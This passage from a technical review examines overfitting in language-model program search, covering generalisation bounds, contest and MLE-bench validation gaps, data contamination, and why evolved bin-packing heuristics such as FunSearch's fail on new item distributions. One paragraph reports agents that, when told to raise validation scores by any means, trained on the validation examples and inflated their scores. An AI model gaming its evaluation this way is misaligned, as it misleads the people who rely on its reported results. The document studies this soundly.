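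A program search breaks the assumption behind this formula, because the model writes each candidate after seeing how earlier ones scored on the same instances. For example, an evaluator might contain 20 yes-or-no questions whose answers are random. The first program is a fixed list of 20 guesses. Each later program flips a different guess, and the search keeps the flip if the score rises. After 21 programs, the search has found all 20 answers and the final program scores 1, but it would average 0.5 on 20 new questions. The error of 0.5 exceeds the limit of 0.41 that the formula gives for 21 programs fixed in advance.

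One way to restore the guarantee is to count every program that the search could have produced, whatever feedback it received. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state a bound of this kind for short descriptions of machine learning methods, and the same argument covers programs. There are at most *V*^(*B*+1) texts of up to *B* tokens from a vocabulary of *V*, and this set exists before the search begins. The error is therefore at most

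√(((*B* + 1) ln *V* + ln(2/*d*)) / (2*n*)).

For programs of up to 200 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit is 0.74 with 2,000 instances. Lowering it to 0.066 would take about 250,000 instances.

Another way is to restrict the feedback and count the possible sequences of replies. In one experiment, Bertran and colleagues told an AI agent only whether each new model beat the best so far. They allowed 50 attempts and stopped after seven improvements. At most 14 million sequences of replies could have led to the seventh improvement, so the agent could have arrived at no more than that many models. The search compared models on 5,000 validation examples, which makes the possible error 4.7 percentage points at the seventh improvement, compared with 2.4 points at the first.

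Perfect scores allow a stronger guarantee. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) considers tasks in which each answer is simply right or wrong, and a search that tries programs in order of length until one gets every training example right. If some program of length *L* solves the task, the error rate on new examples is at most

(*L* ln *A* + ln(2*L*²/*d*)) / *n*,

where *A* is the number of symbols in the programming language. With 128 symbols, 100 characters and 10,000 examples, this gives 0.05, while the general formula for programs of that length gives 0.16. A perfect training score is thus no sign of overfitting if the program is short enough. The result is of little use for packing or scheduling, where programs rarely reach a perfect score, and trying all programs in order of length soon becomes impossible. There are about 10²¹ possible texts of only ten characters.

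The bounds based on counting are often far too pessimistic. They give equal weight to every text, including nonsense that no language model would write, and count programs as different even if they behave almost identically. Hoeffding's inequality also allows for scores scattered over the whole range from 0 to 1, whereas a packing rule's scores on different lists of 5,000 items lie close together. Bertran and colleagues suggest giving likely texts more weight, so that the bound depends on the probability a language model assigns to the text before it is given any instances. If each token of a 200-token program had a probability of one half on average, the bound with 2,000 instances would fall from 0.74 to about 0.19. How to choose a suitable model for those probabilities remains an open question.

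A program can work well even when a bound guarantees nothing about its performance. Measuring how much it has overfitted requires testing it on fresh instances.

### Public and private scores in programming contests

EvoTrace provides such a test, with 121 runs covering four search systems, five language models and 16 tasks. Six tasks are mathematical, and ten come from heuristic contests run by AtCoder, a Japanese programming site. These contests score programs on the quality of their answers to hard optimisation problems. A public set of test cases guided the search. Afterwards, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored each new best program on the private cases that AtCoder uses for its official results. They expressed the change from the starting program to the final one in AtCoder's rating points.

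They count 30 pairs of a run and a problem:

| Search system | Pairs scored | Better on both tests | Better in public, worse in private | No private change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 1 + 1 severe | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 9 | 9 | 12 |

A higher public score was thus as likely to come with a private loss as with a private gain. Six of the nine losses are below 70 points, and two of these, at 1 and 3 points, are hardly evidence of anything. The other three are 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. Three of the gains are between 1,606 and 2,194 points, and the rest are at most 38 points. A loss of almost 2,000 points may mean that the program failed outright on some private cases, which would be a more serious fault than slightly mistuned constants.

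On the problem ahc024, the final programs from OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved their public scores, but on the private tests OpenEvolve's gained 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610. On ahc027, ShinkaEvolve gained points and the other three systems lost points. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the problem predicts overfitting better than the search system does. Each system has only one result per problem, so the data don't show whether a loss came from a weakness in the system or bad luck in that run.

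### How much of the progress is tuning

The edits recorded in EvoTrace help explain where overfitting could come from. Changing constants was the most common type, though other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm, and 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed a software library. About 30 percent of the lines the searches added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. In one run, the search deleted and restored the same cooling rate several times.

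Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how far a search could have got by tuning constants alone. They picked 36 programs from the middle of runs, had a language model list up to eight adjustable constants in each, and left the rest of the code unchanged. A standard optimisation method tried 24 settings of those constants, eight chosen at random and 16 based on earlier results. Tuning raised the score of 22 programs, left eight unchanged and lowered six. Scores could fall because the 24 settings need not include the original one.

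For 15 of the programs, they also compared the tuned score with the best score from the full run. Tuning matched or beat it in 13 cases. In the most extreme, a run on the Heilbronn problem ended at 0.521 after 100 iterations, while a tuned program from the middle of that run reached 0.886. The later iterations of these searches therefore achieved little that a short tuning session could not.

Tuning constants does no harm in these mathematical tasks because they ask only for a single object. But if most of a packing rule's late progress also comes from tuning constants, it may disappear on new instances. Pelleriti and colleagues did not report the same comparison for the contest programs, so the link between tuning and the private losses is plausible but unproven.

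### The gap between validation and test scores on MLE-bench

AI agents that train machine learning models face a similar problem. MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. An agent sees the training data, writes and improves programs for up to 24 hours, and submits one. The benchmark scores the submission on hidden test data and awards a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human competitors.

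In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran several agents on 22 of these competitions. The agents judged their programs by cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other four. For AIDE, an earlier agent, the medal rate implied by these validation scores kept rising over time, while the real medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

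The researchers measured how much this gap lowered medal rates by letting the agents use the hidden test scores. When the agents used test scores for both the search and the final choice, medal rates rose by 9.4 to 16.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. When they used test scores only for the final choice, rates still rose by 9 to 13 points, because the agents had often found a better program than the one they chose using validation scores. The final choice accounted for the entire gain from using test scores in both steps for two agents, and more than 60 percent of it for the others.

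The optimizer's curse applies to test scores too, so the 9 to 13 points overstate what a better validation method could achieve. So does another result, a gain of about 10 points from submitting the three programs with the best validation scores and counting the best test result.

Toledo and colleagues described the gap as systematic overfitting. Some of the same researchers later suspected that flaws in the agents' own evaluations caused the gap instead (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026, *AIRA2*). An agent could split the data differently for each program, so a lucky split could make a poor program look good. Some evaluation code also contained bugs that produced perfect scores on any data.

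Their new system takes evaluation away from the agent. It splits the labelled data once, with 80 percent for training, 10 percent for scoring programs during the search and 10 percent for choosing the final program. The agent sees only the scores on the second part and never its labels. On 30 MLE-bench competitions, the average position on the human leaderboard, where 100 is the top, changed as follows:

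| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the agent itself | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed and hidden | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Performance kept improving for three days with fixed evaluation but stopped improving after the first day without it. The new procedure changes several things at once, so this comparison doesn't identify the cause. In a more specific comparison, Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose final programs by their scores on the data used during the search, and then by their scores on the unused 10 percent. The difference was marginal. If the search had seriously overfitted to its own data, choosing by the unused data should have given clearly better programs. The earlier decline thus seems to have come mostly from noise and faulty scoring, though the researchers expect that real overfitting could still appear with more computation.

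Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting either. Their agents, based on Claude Opus, developed models for eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling, making up to several hundred attempts per task. Validation scores stayed close to scores on separate data throughout. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of successful methods. In one test, they described each new best model in at most 32 tokens, too few to capture the peculiarities of thousands of validation examples. They gave the description to a fresh agent that had the training data but not the validation data. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent's model came within 5 percent of the original or beat it.

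Agents could still overfit. When the researchers gave some of them the validation examples and told them to raise the validation score by any means, many trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the score on separate data. Fresh agents working from descriptions of up to 128 tokens reproduced none of these 38 results and failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64.

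These findings are little reassurance for a search that uses five instances, because the validation sets in that study held at least 5,000 examples and the agents normally saw only a score for each model. With five lists of items, tuning a few constants is enough to produce a gain that does not hold on other lists.

### Benchmark instances in the training data

The language model's training data may also include benchmark instances or good solutions to them. This contamination differs from overfitting because the information comes from the training data, not the evaluator's feedback, so it can raise the score of even the first candidate. The bounds above don't cover contamination because they assume that the instances influence the program only through the search.

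The effect of contamination depends on what the model remembers. If it remembers the answers to particular instances, the score doesn't measure how well the program does on new ones. A program based on a remembered general method may work well everywhere, but the search shouldn't be credited with discovering the method. AtCoder's past contests are public, so the models in EvoTrace may have read strong programs for the same problems. The private tests would not reveal this, because a remembered winning program does well on those too. Kaggle competitions have the same problem, and Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that it may have improved their results. If a model has seen both the validation and the test data, both scores are too high and the gap between them can be small.

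Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that their agents' results came from remembered solutions. First, the agents improved over many attempts instead of starting with their best model. Second, fresh agents did worse when the descriptions became very short, but an agent that remembered the solution would not have needed the description. They also banned ready-made models on tasks where those models' training data might overlap with the validation data. They accept that only data collected after the language model's training would settle whether memory explains the results.

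A task without a known solution offers another kind of evidence. One problem that Aït Aoudia and colleagues set was to decode a radio signal without the reference symbols that receivers normally rely on. Only neural networks had done this before for signals of this design, and the search found an explicit algorithm that performs about as well. The researchers doubt that the language model could have copied such an algorithm from its training data. Their other problem was a much-studied step in radio reception with many known methods, so the program's measured speed and accuracy are better evidence of its value than of its originality.

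## Evolved bin-packing heuristics on new distributions

Distribution shift, *K* − *U* in the earlier notation, is the last of the four sources of error in a score. Online bin packing provides the most detailed evidence about it, because several groups have tested the same few published heuristics on lists unlike those used in the searches.

### First Fit and Best Fit

Researchers usually compare evolved packing rules with two hand-written ones, First Fit and Best Fit. First Fit puts each item into the earliest-opened bin that has room, while Best Fit chooses the fullest bin that has room.

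Suppose bins hold 100 units and items of size 50, 70, 30, 50 and 60 arrive in that order. First Fit and Best Fit both put the 50 into bin 1 and the 70 into bin 2. First Fit then puts the 30 into bin 1, leaving gaps of 20 and 30 units. The next 50 fits neither gap and goes into a third bin, and the 60 needs a fourth. Best Fit instead puts the 30 into bin 2 and fills it. The next 50 then fills bin 1, and the 60 goes into a third bin.

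The items add up to 260 units, so any method needs at least three bins. Studies report the percentage of bins a method uses above a lower bound like this one. Here the excess is zero for Best Fit and 33 percent for First Fit.

### What the searches used and reported

FunSearch produced packing rules for two kinds of item lists. In the first, item sizes are whole numbers drawn uniformly from 20 to 100, and each bin holds 150. These lists match the OR-Library, a public collection whose four sets, OR1 to OR4, contain progressively longer lists. In the second, item sizes are drawn from a Weibull distribution with an average of about 40, and each bin holds 100.

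The searches used very few lists. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) reports that FunSearch used 20 lists of 120 items for the first kind and five lists of 5,000 items for the second. EoH used the same five Weibull lists.

On new lists of the same kinds, the evolved rules did much better than Best Fit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported an excess of 5.30 percent on OR1, against 5.81 for Best Fit, and 2.47 against 4.94 on OR4. Three studies compared the Weibull rules on different lists of 5,000 items and got similar results:

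| Study | Best Fit | FunSearch | EoH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romera-Paredes and colleagues | 3.98% | 0.68% | |
| Liu and colleagues | 4.08% | 0.80% | 0.80% |
| Sim and colleagues | 4.14% | 0.69% | 0.75% |

The last row comes from *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025), a critical study discussed below. Herrmann and Pallez also confirmed the gains on 1,000 new lists of each kind. FunSearch's rule for evenly distributed sizes used about 2 percent fewer bins than Best Fit on lists of 500 items, and Herrmann and Pallez's figures imply that its Weibull rule used roughly 3.3 percent fewer.

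Each Weibull list contains 5,000 independently drawn items, so even one list is a good sample of the distribution, and these gains are therefore not an effect of overfitting to five lists. However, lists drawn from one distribution, no matter how many, provide no information about other distributions.

Newer work still uses this test. *GigaEvo* (2025), which presents an open-source search framework, reports lowering the Weibull excess from FunSearch's 0.68 percent to 0.55 percent. Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, reached 0.64 percent with a simple evolutionary search that used a tenth as many evaluations as FunSearch.

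### Longer and shorter lists

Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" for three kinds of change: a different number of items, different parameters for the same family of distributions, and a different family of instances. A rule can pass a test of one kind and badly fail a test of another.

Menet and colleagues use the term for lists of 10,000 items when the search used lists of 5,000. On longer lists, the excess of FunSearch's Weibull rule falls to 0.32 percent at 10,000 items and 0.03 percent at 100,000, while Best Fit stays near 4 percent.

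This improvement is less surprising when the excess is converted into bins. An average item takes up about 40 percent of a bin, so 1,000 items need at least 400 bins or so. Applied to the results that Liu and colleagues published for EoH, this gives the approximate number of bins above the lower bound:

| Items | Best Fit | FunSearch | EoH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| 5,000 | 82 | 16 | 16 |
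| 10,000 | 164 | 13 | 25 |

FunSearch's rule wastes about 15 bins regardless of the list's length. At 100,000 items, its excess of 0.03 percent is about 12 bins. The percentage falls because the list gets longer, so this test is easier than the one used in the search.

The rule has less of an advantage over Best Fit on shorter lists, saving only about five bins with 1,000 items. Herrmann and Pallez found that on lists of fewer than 90 items, FunSearch's rule for evenly distributed sizes did worse than Best Fit on average, even though the sizes came from the distribution used in the search. The Weibull rule did even worse relative to Best Fit on short lists. Both rules keep space free for later items, and that space is wasted if the list ends before those items arrive.

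### Other parameters of the same distribution

Liu and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" to mean a change in bin capacity, which they raised from 100 to 500 in steps of 100. On lists of 1,000 items, FunSearch's excess rose from 3.78 to 6.75 percent and exceeded Best Fit's at capacities of 300 and above, while EoH's excess stayed between 2.10 and 2.24 percent. On lists of 5,000 or 10,000 items, both evolved rules did better than Best Fit at every capacity.

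Some of the same researchers later obtained a far worse result for FunSearch's rule. In *EoH-S*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also tested lists of 1,000 items with a bin capacity of 500. The excess was 61.7 percent for FunSearch and 1.24 percent for both EoH and Best Fit.

Best Fit's scores suggest that the two tests disagree because they scaled item sizes differently. In the earlier test, its excess fell only from 4.87 to 4.50 percent as capacity rose, so the item sizes had probably grown along with the bins, which makes it nearly the same packing problem in smaller units. In the later test, the sizes probably stayed near 40 while the bins became five times as large. A thousand such items need about 81 bins, so one extra bin is an excess of 1.2 percent, which matches Best Fit's score. FunSearch's rule used about 50 extra bins.

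The *EoH-S* study also included 128 Weibull lists with the original capacity of 100 but only 200 to 2,000 items, and with slightly different distributions:

| Items | Best Fit | FunSearch | EoH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–500 | 6.3% | 25.1% | 12.2% |
| 500–1,000 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| 1,000–2,000 | 3.7% | 13.3% | 7.5% |

Here both published rules did much worse than Best Fit. But on the six test sets with larger bins, EoH's rule beat Best Fit five times and matched it once. No single label such as "Weibull" predicts how well the rule transfers, so an accurate description would have to specify the bin capacity, the item sizes and the length of the list.

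Herrmann and Pallez changed the parameters of the distributions and found that the evolved rules were not robust to this. On one of the new Weibull distributions, FunSearch's rule did so badly that its results did not fit on the chart.

### Ten heuristics on twelve datasets

Sim and colleagues ran the broadest test, using other families of instances. Besides First Fit and Best Fit, they included three hand-written rules. Next Fit keeps only one bin open and starts a new one whenever an item doesn't fit. Worst Fit puts each item in the emptiest bin, and Almost Worst Fit tries the second emptiest first.

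They compared these with five evolved rules. Three came from FunSearch. FS1 and FS2 were evolved on the lists with evenly distributed sizes, and FSW was evolved on the Weibull lists. The other two were EoH and EoC, a version of EoH in which the language model writes code without first describing the idea in words.

The 12 datasets contain 6,064 lists. The smallest dataset has ten lists, and one dataset of randomly generated lists has 3,840. Bin capacities range from 50 to 1.5 million, and some lists have fewer than 30 items while others have a million. Sim and colleagues left out OR1 and OR2 because the searches had used lists from the same distribution.

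They measured performance in three ways:

- **Average excess** is the mean percentage of bins above the lower bound, which they calculated by dividing the total size of the items by the bin capacity.
- **Falkenauer fitness** raises the filled share of each bin to a power and averages the results, which rewards full bins. With a power of 2, one full and one half-full bin score 0.625, while two bins that are each three-quarters full score 0.5625.
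- **Wins** are the percentage of lists on which a rule uses the fewest bins of the ten, with ties counted as wins.

Best Fit ranked first by average excess and had the lowest excess, sometimes tied, on ten of the 12 datasets. It also won 92 percent of the lists in the median dataset, compared with 50 percent for EoC and 18 percent for First Fit. Falkenauer fitness showed the same pattern as average excess. The evolved rules ranked as follows:

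| Rule | Overall rank by average excess | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| FS1 | 2nd | Tied for first on one dataset |
| EoC | 4th | First on a Weibull dataset and tied for first on another |
| FS2 | 8th | First on one dataset |
| EoH | 8th | Never first, never last |
| FSW | 10th | Last on every dataset |

The paper ranks FS2 eighth in one passage and EoH eighth in another, so one of these ranks must be wrong. EoC's rank also contradicts earlier results from Liu and colleagues, who reported that EoC overfitted badly, with an excess of 149 percent on Weibull lists of 1,000 items, and that EoH was far better. Sim and colleagues point out this contradiction but don't explain it.

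FSW's failure is better established. In the same study, the rule had an excess of 0.69 percent on 5,000-item lists of the kind used in the search, almost exactly the published FunSearch figure. An error in copying or running the code therefore probably didn't cause its poor results elsewhere.

### What an excess of 113 percent means

FSW's overall excess was 113.21, compared with 5.85 for Best Fit. The paper's conclusion calls these figures averages, which is consistent with the results on individual datasets. They cannot be sums over all datasets, as a chart in the paper describes them, because Best Fit had an excess of 9.6 percent on one dataset alone and no excess can be negative, so its sum would be at least 9.6.

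The paper doesn't specify whether each dataset or each list has equal weight. If datasets are weighted equally, the ten lists in the smallest dataset together count as much as the 3,840 in the largest. If lists are weighted equally, the random dataset accounts for 63 percent of the total weight.

An average of this kind also gives more influence to datasets with small items, because a bad rule can have a higher percentage excess on them. A rule that put every item into its own bin would have an excess of 150 percent for items averaging two-fifths of a bin and 400 percent for items averaging one-fifth. A few such datasets could produce much of FSW's total, so the ratio of almost 20 between FSW and Best Fit is a poor guide to any particular workload.

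Still, an average excess of 113 percent is very bad, because it is above the limit for Next Fit, a rule that never looks back at earlier bins. Next Fit opens a new bin only when the next item would overfill the current one. Any two neighbouring bins therefore hold more than one bin's worth of items between them, so the excess can never be much above 100 percent, except on very short lists. FSW also came last on every dataset, so its low rank does not depend on how the datasets are weighted.

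### Retuning the constants

The evolved rules contain constants that the language model chose, such as the thresholds in FS1. Sim and colleagues tested whether other values would work better. For four of the rules, they used irace, a standard tuning program, with 5,000 evaluations on five new lists from the distribution used in the original search. For EoC, which has only two constants, they tried every combination in a small range and found no improvement.

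Across the 12 datasets, tuning improved the average excess by less than 1 percent of its value for FS2 and FSW, but worsened it by 1 percent for EoH and 2.5 percent for FS1. Sim and colleagues suggest that the rules are so specialised that no amount of tuning would make them general.

The experiment doesn't fully support this, because the tuning lists came from the original distributions. It shows that the constants already suited those distributions, but not whether new constants could adapt the rules to different ones.

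Tuning also made FS1 much worse on the kind of list it was evolved on. Its excess on OR4 rose from 2.47 to 5.16 percent, above Best Fit's 4.94. The tuning program may have overfitted, because it used only five lists, while FunSearch had used 20.

Herrmann and Pallez ran the missing experiment with a simpler rule, which they based on their study of the evolved ones. The rule uses a bin only if the item fits tightly enough or leaves enough space, and a separate threshold sets each limit. When they chose the thresholds separately for each distribution, the best version did better than Best Fit and the evolved rules on every distribution they tested. On the original Weibull distribution, it used 0.12 percent fewer bins than FSW and 0.15 percent fewer than EoH.

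### Lists evolved for one winner

Sim and colleagues also reversed the search, keeping the rules fixed and using an evolutionary algorithm to find lists on which one chosen rule used fewer bins than all nine others. Item sizes were between 20 and 100, and the algorithm evolved the order in which the items arrived. It found 100 such lists for every rule except Next Fit.

They then tested each rule on the 800 lists evolved for the other eight and counted how often it came within 1 percent of the winning number of bins. The table compares this with the same measure on the lists each rule did not win in the 12 datasets:

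| Rule | Evolved lists | 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| FS2 | 28% | 27% |
| FS1 | 20% | 30% |
| Best Fit | 12% | 40% |
| EoC | 10% | 13% |
| First Fit | 9% | 20% |
| EoH | 1% | 1.3% |
| FSW | 0% | 0.07% |

FS2, which ranked eighth in the main benchmark, comes first on the evolved lists, and Best Fit falls to third. This is probably because the item sizes in all these lists are evenly distributed from 20 to 100, as they were in the lists on which FunSearch evolved FS1 and FS2. The researchers conclude that the two rules generalise within this distribution but not to others.

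The ranking thus depends on the choice of lists, and the evolved lists are very unusual because the algorithm selected each one for making a particular rule win. Even Worst Fit, a poor rule in general, beats every competitor on 100 lists, so the existence of such lists is little evidence of how useful a rule is.

### Were the test lists fair?

Many of the benchmark's datasets were made for offline packing, where the program sees all the items before it starts. Sim and colleagues shuffled these lists to remove any helpful order, but shuffling doesn't make the item sizes typical of online packing. Two datasets also have very short lists, of 100 and 120 items, and evolved rules can do badly on short lists even when the item sizes are familiar. Because the benchmark combines the effects of list length, bin capacity and item size, a low rank doesn't show which of them is responsible.

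But the objection cannot explain FSW's failure. One dataset came from a study of online packing and has 29 Weibull lists of a million items each, with bins of capacity 100. Its lists differ from those used in the search in length and in the distribution's parameters. FSW had previously done well on longer lists, but it still came last on this dataset. The tests by Herrmann and Pallez and those in *EoH-S* used newly generated lists rather than offline datasets, and FunSearch's Weibull rule failed on many of those too.

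### When a specialist is worth having

A rule made for one distribution can be useful even if it works poorly on others. A warehouse that packs the same mix of goods every day would benefit from a rule that wastes 0.7 percent of its bins instead of 4 percent. Romera-Paredes and colleagues expected program search to be used for "automatically tailored algorithms", and Herrmann and Pallez call the poor transfer unsurprising for rules optimised on a single distribution.

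How stable the mix must be depends on the cost of a mismatch. On matching lists of 5,000 items, FSW's excess is 3.45 points lower than Best Fit's. On the benchmark, it is 107.36 points higher. If unfamiliar work resembled the benchmark average, FSW would be worth using only if such work made up less than

3.45 / (3.45 + 107.36) ≈ 3.1 percent

of the total, measured by the number of bins needed. This is a rough figure, since the benchmark average depends so heavily on the choice of datasets. The Weibull lists of a million items also show that it is not enough to know the family of the distribution, because its parameters matter too.

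FS1 is a much safer specialist than FSW. It halves Best Fit's excess on OR4 and stays close to Best Fit on most of the other datasets. A heuristic can therefore specialise without doing much worse elsewhere, but the search scores could not have shown that FS1 was safe and FSW was not.

When the distribution is known, an expensive search may be unnecessary. Sim and colleagues cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch experiment, while Herrmann and Pallez tuned their two thresholds on a laptop in minutes. However, Herrmann and Pallez had the evolved rules to study, and they acknowledge that knowing Best Fit could be beaten may have helped them. With fixed thresholds, their rule is also specialized to a particular distribution. It can use up to *c*/(*c* − *b*) times as many bins as necessary, where *c* is the capacity and *b* the larger threshold. With their values for the original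 Weibull lists, *c* = 100 and *b* = 21, that is up to 27 percent more bins than necessary.

Another response is to search on more varied lists. In *EoH-S*, Liu and colleagues reran FunSearch on the 128 lists of 200 to 2,000 items. The resulting rules no longer failed badly on larger bins, but they lost nearly all their advantage over Best Fit. On the shortest lists used in the search, their average excess was 6.23 percent, against 6.27 percent for Best Fit. The search was limited to 2,000 candidates, compared with a million in the original FunSearch, so a longer search might have found a better general rule.

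The researchers' own method evolves a set of ten rules that each do well on different lists. It lowered the excess on those shortest lists to 5.15 percent, but this figure counts only the best of the ten rules on each list, which is known only after all ten have packed it. An online packer must place each item as it arrives, so it cannot switch afterward to the rule that would have done best.

Anyone using such a set therefore needs a way to choose a rule in advance. *LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection* (2025) evolves separate rules for different classes of list and has a language model or a trained classifier pick among them. It reports better results than using a single EoH rule for every class. Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri (2026), in *MOSAIC*, cite Sim and colleagues' findings as a reason to evolve the instances as well. Their system looks for instances on which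 two current rules perform very differently, then evolves specialized rules for the kinds of instance it finds.

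## Why the bin-packing heuristics stop working when the items change

The evolved packing rules save bins by sometimes leaving an open bin unused until a better-fitting item arrives. Herrmann and Pallez studied the rules' code and decisions and concluded that this works only when the list is long and contains few small items. Every list in the FunSearch experiments had few small items, so nobody could tell from the scores how much the rules relied on that condition.

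### One decision, step by step

FS1, FunSearch's rule for items of size 20 to 100 and bins of capacity 150, looks only at the gap that an item would leave in a bin. Its ten thresholds give these priorities:

| Gap left in the bin | Priority |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| More than 21 | 0.99 |

The item goes into the bin with the highest priority, and ties go to the earliest bin. An empty bin is always available, and even an item of 100 leaves a gap of 50 there, so there is always a bin with a priority of at least 0.99. The rule therefore never leaves a gap of 8 to 21, because those gaps have lower priorities. It chooses a bin where the item leaves a gap of at most 7 if there is one, and otherwise the first bin where the item leaves a gap of more than 21.

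Suppose an item of 60 arrives and the only open bin with room for it has 75 units free. FS1 assigns a priority of 0.97 to that bin, where the item would leave a gap of 15, and 0.99 to an empty bin, where it would leave a gap of 90. FS1 therefore opens a new bin, while Best Fit would use the open one.

No item is smaller than 20, so the gap of 15 left by Best Fit would stay empty, wasting a tenth of the bin. FS1 keeps all 75 units available. A later item of 68 to 75 would fill the bin almost completely, and one of 20 to 53 would leave room for another item. Gaps of 20 and 21 are nearly as bad as 15, because only items of 20 or 21 can fit.

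Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already described this strategy in general terms and noted that Best Fit leaves gaps of 18 and 19 that no item can fill. Herrmann and Pallez tested their own, more precise account by writing a simplified rule that uses Best Fit for gaps below 7 and First Fit for gaps above 21. On 1,000 lists of 500 items, this rule used as many bins as FS1 in 68.8 percent of cases, and the difference was always less than two bins.

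### When the sizes change

If small items are common, a later item can fill a gap of 15, so opening a new bin to avoid that gap gains nothing. FS1 also keeps small items out of spaces where they would fit. If every item has size 5, FS1 stops filling a bin when 25 units are free, because the next item would leave 20. Each bin then holds 25 items instead of 30, so FS1 uses 20 percent more bins than Best Fit, which wastes no space.

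A higher minimum item size causes a different problem. If the smallest item were 30, no item could fill a gap of 22 to 29, but FS1 would still leave such gaps.

The thresholds are also fixed numbers of units. If the items and bins were all 100 times larger, FS1 would avoid only gaps of 8 to 21 units in bins of 15,000 and behave almost exactly like First Fit. Several datasets in the 12-dataset benchmark have bins of 10,000 units or more, which probably helps explain why FS1 stayed close to Best Fit there.

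A shortage of small items does not guarantee that a rule can beat Best Fit. Asta, Özcan and Parkes (2016), in *CHAMP*, evolved packing rules without a language model. Each rule was a table of scores, one for every combination of item size and free space. They measured how full the bins were on lists of 100,000 items:

| Bin capacity | Item sizes | Best Fit | Best evolved rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20–100 | 95.82% | 97.88% |
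| 20 | 5–10 | 91.55% | 98.42% |
| 15 | 5–10 | 99.62% | 99.63% |

The last two cases have the same item sizes, but only the first leaves much room to improve on Best Fit. In the second, the bin capacity is 15, so every size can be paired with another to fill the bin exactly, such as 6 with 9, and Best Fit usually finds that pairing.

At the other extreme, Best Fit can pack items almost perfectly when their sizes go down to zero. Herrmann and Pallez cite a 1984 result by Jon Bentley and colleagues for item sizes spread evenly between zero and an upper limit of at most half a bin. With high probability, First Fit and Best Fit waste a constant total amount of space on such lists, however long the list becomes.

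### Why the gain needs a long list

In the earlier example, 8 of the 81 possible sizes would leave at most 7 of the 75 free units empty, so about one item in ten is suitable. The list may end before a suitable item arrives, but that happens only at the end, and a long list provides many earlier chances to use the space that the rule has kept free.

The published FunSearch results show this when the percentages are converted into bins, again at about 400 bins per 1,000 items:

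| Items per list | Best Fit excess | FunSearch excess | Approximate bins saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5.81% | 5.30% | 0.2 |
| 250 | 6.06% | 4.19% | 1.9 |
| 500 | 5.37% | 3.11% | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.94% | 2.47% | 9.9 |

The rule saves roughly one more bin for every 90 extra items. If this trend holds for smaller instances, the saving falls to zero at about 100 items. This is close to the threshold Herrmann and Pallez found, where FS1 loses to Best Fit below 90 items.

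Other evolved rules show the same pattern. Asta and colleagues found that Best Fit beat their rules on lists of 50 items but lost on very long ones. *RAISE* (2026), whose search looks for difficult lists to train on, reports that Best Fit is still strong at 1,000 items but clearly loses to the new rule at 5,000 or more. The paper attributes the difference to short lists being easier to pack, but the disadvantage of keeping space free could also contribute.

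FunSearch's precautions could not expose the dependence on item size. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose their final rule using a separate validation set of 20 lists with 250 items each. These lists were longer than the training lists, but their item sizes had the same range, 20 to 100. In one set of Weibull experiments, the researchers also excluded programs that explicitly used the number of bins, so that the rules would work on lists of other lengths. However, a rule can still depend on length indirectly, through the space it keeps free.

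### The Weibull rule

FSW, FunSearch's rule for the Weibull lists, is only a few lines long but much harder to understand. For an item of size *s*, a bin with *b* units free and a capacity of *c*, it first computes

*f* = (*b* − *c*)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³.

This value is usually higher for fuller bins. The rule then negates it unless the item fits the bin exactly. If the code stopped there, an item would go into a bin that it fills exactly or, if there is none, usually into an empty one. But the last line subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score.

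Suppose an item of 50 arrives when there are two open bins, with 60 and 75 units free, followed by an empty bin of capacity 100. The formula gives these scores for the two possible orders of the open bins:

| Free space, in order | Scores before the last line | Final scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 75, 100 | −33.5, −14.8, −4.1 | −33.5, 18.7, 10.7 | Bin with 75 free |
| 75, 60, 100 | −14.8, −33.5, −4.1 | −14.8, −18.7, 29.4 | Empty bin |

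The bins have the same free space in both cases, but swapping their order changes the decision.

Herrmann and Pallez could not work out FSW's general behaviour from this code, so they ran it on 50,000 items and compared each decision with that of Worst Fit, which chooses the emptiest open bin. When FSW used an open bin, it usually chose the same one as Worst Fit. It often opened a new bin instead, mostly when Worst Fit would have left a gap of less than about 20.

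They concluded that FSW puts an item in a bin it fits exactly if there is one, otherwise in the emptiest open bin if that would leave a gap of more than about 20, and otherwise in a new bin. The number 20 does not appear in the code, and the description is only approximate. By this description, the item in the second row of the table should go into the bin with 75 units free, but FSW opens a new one.

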